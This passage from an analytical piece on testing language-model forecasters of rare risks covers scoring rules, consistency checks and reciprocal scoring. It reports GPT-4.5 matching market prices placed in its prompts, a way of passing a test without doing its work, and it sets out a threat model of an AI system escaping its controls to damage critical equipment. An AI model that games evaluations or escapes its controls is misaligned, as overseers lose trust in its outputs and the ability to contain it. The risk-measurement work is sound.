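The figures for the game's distributions come from 28 models, and the Brier figure comes from 27 of them. The correlation of −0.42 has a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02, so its size is uncertain, but the similar results elsewhere make the correlation more convincing.

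The problem arose when a quantity's growth accelerated and then stopped. More capable models extrapolated the growth more strongly, so their 90th percentiles were much too high when the growth ended, while their 10th percentiles changed little. When growth was linear, the more capable models did better, even though the series crashed in the same way.

The measles data cover 1,339 seasons in US states and territories between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. The models saw 12 weeks of case numbers and forecast the following weeks. Merrill and colleagues did not select seasons for unusually high peaks or unusually fast falls in cases, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease helped. Among 23 models tested with and without this information, it changed the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

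Identifying a possible turning point didn't always prevent a bad forecast. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, it wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but it still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

An invented example shows how the scores differ. Two forecasters both give a 30% chance to more than 1,000 measles cases, and 500 occur. One spreads the 30% evenly between 1,000 and 3,000 cases, and the other spreads it evenly between 1,000 and 101,000. Both have a Brier penalty of 0.09 on whether there will be more than 1,000 cases. But the range above 1,000 adds 60 to the first forecaster's CRPS and 3,000 to the second's.

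If the forecasts are the same below 1,000, the logarithmic penalties are also identical, because the score depends only on the probability curve at the actual outcome. Merrill and colleagues recommend either the CRPS or the logarithmic score for testing the tails of a forecast, but the two could give different results for this fault. The logarithmic score penalises an exaggerated upper tail only to the extent that the tail takes probability away from the actual outcome. If there had been 50,000 cases, the first forecaster would have received an infinite logarithmic penalty.

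The experiments therefore show capable models exaggerating runaway growth, which is a different fault from overlooking disasters. In the worst measles seasons, the higher forecasts were closer to the actual peaks. The events were also not rare. An empire's treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the simulated games, and its territory, population and number of cities each declined in 35% to 48% of them. A 90% point concerns outcomes with a one-in-ten chance, so we can learn little from it about outcomes with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

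A simulation could also test probabilities of rare events. If researchers replayed a game 11,000 times, they would expect an event with a 0.1% chance to occur 11 times, which is enough to expose a forecaster that gave it a 0.01% chance. But success in the game might not carry over to the real world, because the forecaster could do well by understanding the game's rules, and nobody has equivalent rules for the real world.

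### Consistency between related forecasts

Some errors show up as soon as a forecaster answers two related questions. The chance of an accident within ten years can't be lower than the chance within one year. If a model gives 0.1% for both, this implies that a first accident is practically impossible in the other nine years, and the model probably didn't take the length of the period into account.

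*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* measures contradictions by how much someone could gain from them with certainty. Suppose a model gives an accident a 0.1% chance and, when asked separately, gives "no accident" 99%. The second answer implies a 1% chance of an accident. Let *p* and *p*′ be the two answers. Someone who replaces them with a consistent pair can lower the total logarithmic penalty, whatever happens, by up to

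−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *p*′)) + √((1 − *p*)*p*′)).

Here the gain is 0.0047 nats, and the replacement gives the accident a 0.32% chance, roughly midway between 0.1% and 1% on a logarithmic scale. If the model had instead given 50% and 50.9% to the two sides of a coin, the same gap of 0.9 percentage points would have allowed a gain of only 0.00008 nats. The logarithmic version of this check is therefore far more sensitive to contradictions about rare events.

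A forecaster can pass the check with the wrong probability. One who gives the accident 0.01% and "no accident" 99.99% passes even if the true chance is 1%. A developer can also make a model pass without teaching it anything. *Consistency Checks* describes ArbitrageForecaster, a program that adjusts a model's answers to remove contradictions. This can improve the score, as in the example, but if both original answers were a hundred times too low, the adjusted answer will be too.

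### Precursors

A forecaster can also give probabilities for the steps that lead to an accident, which happen more often than the accident itself. In the earlier example, a system had a 10% chance of getting past its controls, then a 5% chance of reaching critical equipment, and then a 20% chance of doing serious damage, for an overall probability of 0.1%.

How much this helps depends on which step the forecaster gets wrong. If the forecaster gives the first step 1% when it should be 10%, about 100 systems are enough to reveal the error, compared with 11,000 for the accident as a whole. If the forecaster instead gives the last step 2% when it should be 20%, the test needs about 45 systems that have already reached the equipment. Only one system in 200 gets that far by itself, so finding 45 would take about 9,000 systems, not many fewer than the test based on whole accidents.

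Testers can save most of that effort by placing 45 systems next to a copy of the equipment and seeing what they do. Parulekar and Liu's method similarly copies the states that came closest to the target. However, a system that got past real controls may be more capable or more determined than one that testers put there, so the 20% measured in the test could be too low.

A forecaster who gets every step right could still miss an accident that happens another way, such as an operator following a system's bad advice. Yang and colleagues point out a more general difficulty. The ideal measure of progress towards a rare event is the chance that it will eventually happen, given what has happened so far. Before anything has happened, this chance is the probability being estimated. So whoever chooses the precursors must already know which events make a disaster more likely.

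### Small risks with known answers

A tester can check whether a forecaster can handle very small probabilities by asking about risks that are already known. The chance of twenty heads in a row is just under one in a million. Death records give the rates of many unusual accidents, and the experiments with rare outputs provide hundreds more probabilities. The tester can compare the forecaster's probability with the known one without waiting to see whether the event happens.

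If the test covers very different levels of risk, a measure based on relative error, such as the Itakura-Saito loss, suits this comparison better than the logarithmic score. Reporting a probability of 1 in 10,000 for twenty heads in a row raises the expected logarithmic penalty by only 0.00009 nats, even though the answer is about a hundred times too high.

Known risks can also help a forecaster express a small probability. A questioner can ask whether an accident is more or less likely than drawing the one winning ticket out of 1,000, then repeat the question with 30 tickets if the answer is "more" or 30,000 if it is "less". If the lottery sizes are spaced about half a power of ten apart, five questions are enough to place any probability between one in ten and one in a billion within a factor of about three. The forecaster never has to write a row of zeros and cannot mistakenly report a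 probability of exactly zero.

But a model can calculate the chance of twenty heads, or look up how often lightning kills people, without knowing anything about AI accidents. Success shows that it can use the scale, but it may still not know where an unfamiliar risk belongs on it. The comparisons might also influence the answer. If they are all about one in a million, a forecaster with no firm view may choose a probability close to that.

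### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring rewards a forecaster for predicting another group's median forecast. It tests whether the forecaster can work out what other careful people would conclude from the same information. If the other group is accurate, the method should favour accurate forecasts.

When probabilities are small, the published forecast can depend heavily on how the organisers measure closeness to the other group's median. Suppose a forecaster thinks that median is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. If the organisers calculate the expected logarithmic penalty as though the median were the true probability, the best report is the ordinary average, 0.505%. If they use the squared difference between the logarithms of the two forecasts, the best report is 0.1%, about a fifth as large.

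The test misses any misconception that both groups share, and it can also discourage forecasters from reporting their most valuable knowledge. Suppose one forecaster inspects a system and finds a fault that raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If the forecaster expects the other group to know nothing about the fault, reporting 0.1% gives the best reciprocal score. The forecaster would have to tell the other group about the fault before an honest report could score well.

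Language models can pass a reciprocal test by copying. According to ForecastBench's managers, quoted by Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Organisers of a reciprocal test can hide the other group's current answers, but that group's earlier forecasts may be in a model's training data. A model that reproduced the superforecasters' published probability of 0.0001% for human extinction from AI by 2030 could predict a similar group's answer very well without assessing whether the figure was a hundred times too low.
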